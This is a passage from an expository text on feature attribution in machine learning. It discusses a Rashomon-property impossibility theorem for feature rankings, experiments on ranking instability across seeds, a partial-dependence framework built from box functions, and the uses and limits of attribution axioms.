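Suppose two features are always equal in the training data. The models $z_1$, $z_2$ and $(z_1+z_2)/2$ then make identical predictions on that data. With a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$, their attributions are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1/2,1/2)$, respectively. Each attribution is correct for its own model, but anyone who wants to know which feature matters gets a different answer from each model.

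Caraker and colleagues base an impossibility theorem on this problem. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, for example the average size of each feature's SHAP value over many inputs, and define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first is more important in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
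- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair.

This has nothing to do with completeness in the earlier sense of budget balance.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, the first is more important in one model and the second is more important in another. Researchers call this the Rashomon property. The theorem follows because a complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. The lower-ranked feature is more important in some model, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

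Almost all of this follows from the definitions. Stability requires one fixed ranking, faithfulness requires that ranking to agree with every model, and under the Rashomon property, the models disagree. In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues call this version "trivially impossible" and contrast it with Kenneth Arrow's much deeper theorem on voting. They had a computer check their proofs, but this shows only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

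Faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. Faithfulness requires the first feature to rank above the second for one model and below it for the other, which no fixed ranking can do. The summary "pick two" is therefore wrong under these definitions. Ties help only under a weaker version of faithfulness, which lets a ranking tie two features but never reverse a model's order. Under that version, the three properties can't all hold together, but any two of them can.

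The definitions don't determine how often real models rank features differently. If two features play the same role in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank higher, so any fixed order is wrong for half the models, ignoring exact ties. In a breast cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues report something close to this for two measurements of tumour size, whose order was reversed in 48% of cases.

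They also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 of the datasets, or 68%, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

They call the 68% a conservative lower bound, but it could also be too high. One pair that exceeds the threshold is enough to count a dataset as unstable, and large datasets have many pairs. A pair whose order is reversed in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold in a sample of 20. If 30 such pairs were independent, the chance that at least one exceeds it would be about 90%.

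Their formula for how strongly boosted trees favour one of two correlated features also goes beyond the definitions, but it fits the measurements poorly. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the trees use the favoured feature 5.26 times as often as the other. The measured ratios ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth.

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average importance over models trained with different seeds and report ties between interchangeable features. Averaging alone doesn't produce these ties, because the averages of two interchangeable features will usually differ slightly, and which one is larger is random. Someone still has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

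Whether instability is a defect depends on the purpose of the explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the existence of many equally good models a deeper obstacle than unfaithful explanations, because even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary. It is arbitrary as an account of the data, since training with another random seed would have produced a different explanation. But a rejected applicant is entitled to know what the lender's model did, and a faithful explanation of that model isn't wrong just because other models exist. The lender may still need to justify choosing that model, which no attribution can do.

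### Starting from simple functions

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider the usual axioms too restrictive and keep only linearity. They argue that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy resembles multiplying each feature's slope by its change from the baseline. For smooth models, they show that the attributions equal this product plus a remainder, which is bounded if the method is suitably continuous and the model isn't too curved.

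However, the remainder can be larger than the attributions. In the running example, both slopes at the input are 27, so the product gives 54 and 27, whereas Integrated Gradients gives 18 and 9. The continuity condition, which requires models with nearly the same outputs to have nearly the same attributions, also excludes Integrated Gradients. For example, the outputs of the model $0.1\sin(100(z_1 - z_2))$ stay between −0.1 and 0.1, but Integrated Gradients assigns its features 10 and −10 between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, because the slopes are steep all along the line. The argument therefore shows that the axioms leave little freedom for nearly linear models, on which the main methods differ little anyway.

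Their alternative starts with models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Suppose there are two features, both between 0 and 1, and the box contains the values of feature 1 from $a$ to $b$ and those of feature 2 from $c$ to $d$. If feature 1 lies in its interval, it gets an attribution of $d - c$, and otherwise it gets zero. The reasoning is that when the box covers most values of feature 2, the output depends mainly on feature 1. One can approximate any continuous model by a sum of such boxes, each multiplied by a constant. Linearity gives the attributions for the sum, and as the boxes shrink, they approach

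$$\phi_1(x,f) = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy, \qquad \phi_2(x,f) = \int_0^1 f(y, x_2)\,dy.$$

Each feature gets the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies. Statisticians already use this measure, which they call partial dependence.

Abandoning the axioms causes visible problems. If we measure both features of the running example in pairs, the input becomes $(1, \tfrac12)$ and the model becomes $8(z_1+z_2)^3$. The attributions are then 30 and 10, which add up to 40 instead of 27. If the model is just $z_1$, feature 2 gets 1/2 even though the model does not depend on it.

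Other attributions for the boxes lead to other methods. In general, each attribution is a weighted sum or integral of the model's outputs,

$$\phi_j(x,f) = \int f(y)\,d\mu_{j,x}(y),$$

where the weights $\mu_{j,x}$ can be positive or negative. Taimeskhanov and Garreau recover several existing methods this way, including one that averages the output over examples with the same value of the feature. They also look for weights that best identify the important features of a linear model, but this requires knowing which features are important to begin with.

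The framework alone doesn't make attributions informative. With only one feature, the partial-dependence attribution is just the model's output, so $f$ and $g$ from the start of this section still get the same value. But the framework also allows a method that distinguishes them. If the weights are 1 slightly above the input and −1 slightly below it, the attribution is the change in output between those two points, which is positive for $f$ and negative for $g$. This would require the features' range to extend beyond 1. The method violates completeness, but it answers the applicant's question for a change of that size, following the advice to define the task first.

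### What the axioms are good for

Axioms can still rule out definite mistakes. The dummy axiom, applied to the model, excludes methods such as conditional-expectation Shapley that give credit to features the model never uses. Implementation invariance excludes methods whose results depend on how a programmer arranged the same calculation. An experiment might miss either fault, depending on its test cases.

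*Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that axioms make methods comparable. A proof that a method satisfies completeness holds for every dataset, whereas a benchmark result may not carry over to another. Researchers can also use axioms to show that two methods are the same or to explain why they differ. This is useful because attribution methods often disagree. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It proposes that researchers report the choices behind an attribution, such as the baseline and the path, along with the numbers.

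Comparability is not a reason to trust one method over another. The survey goes too far when it says that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The question of whether raising a feature by 0.1 will raise the output has a correct answer, which a user can find by running the model.

The axioms do make an attribution informative about comparisons with the baseline. If only one feature differs between the baseline and the input, completeness and the rule that an unchanged feature gets nothing make that feature's attribution equal to the whole difference in output. In the earlier loan example, the applicant could therefore see exactly how much her missing collateral counted against her. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this, because it concerns changes too small to reach the baseline. An applicant who can match the baseline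 learns something useful from the attribution, while one who can only move part of the way needs to query the model.
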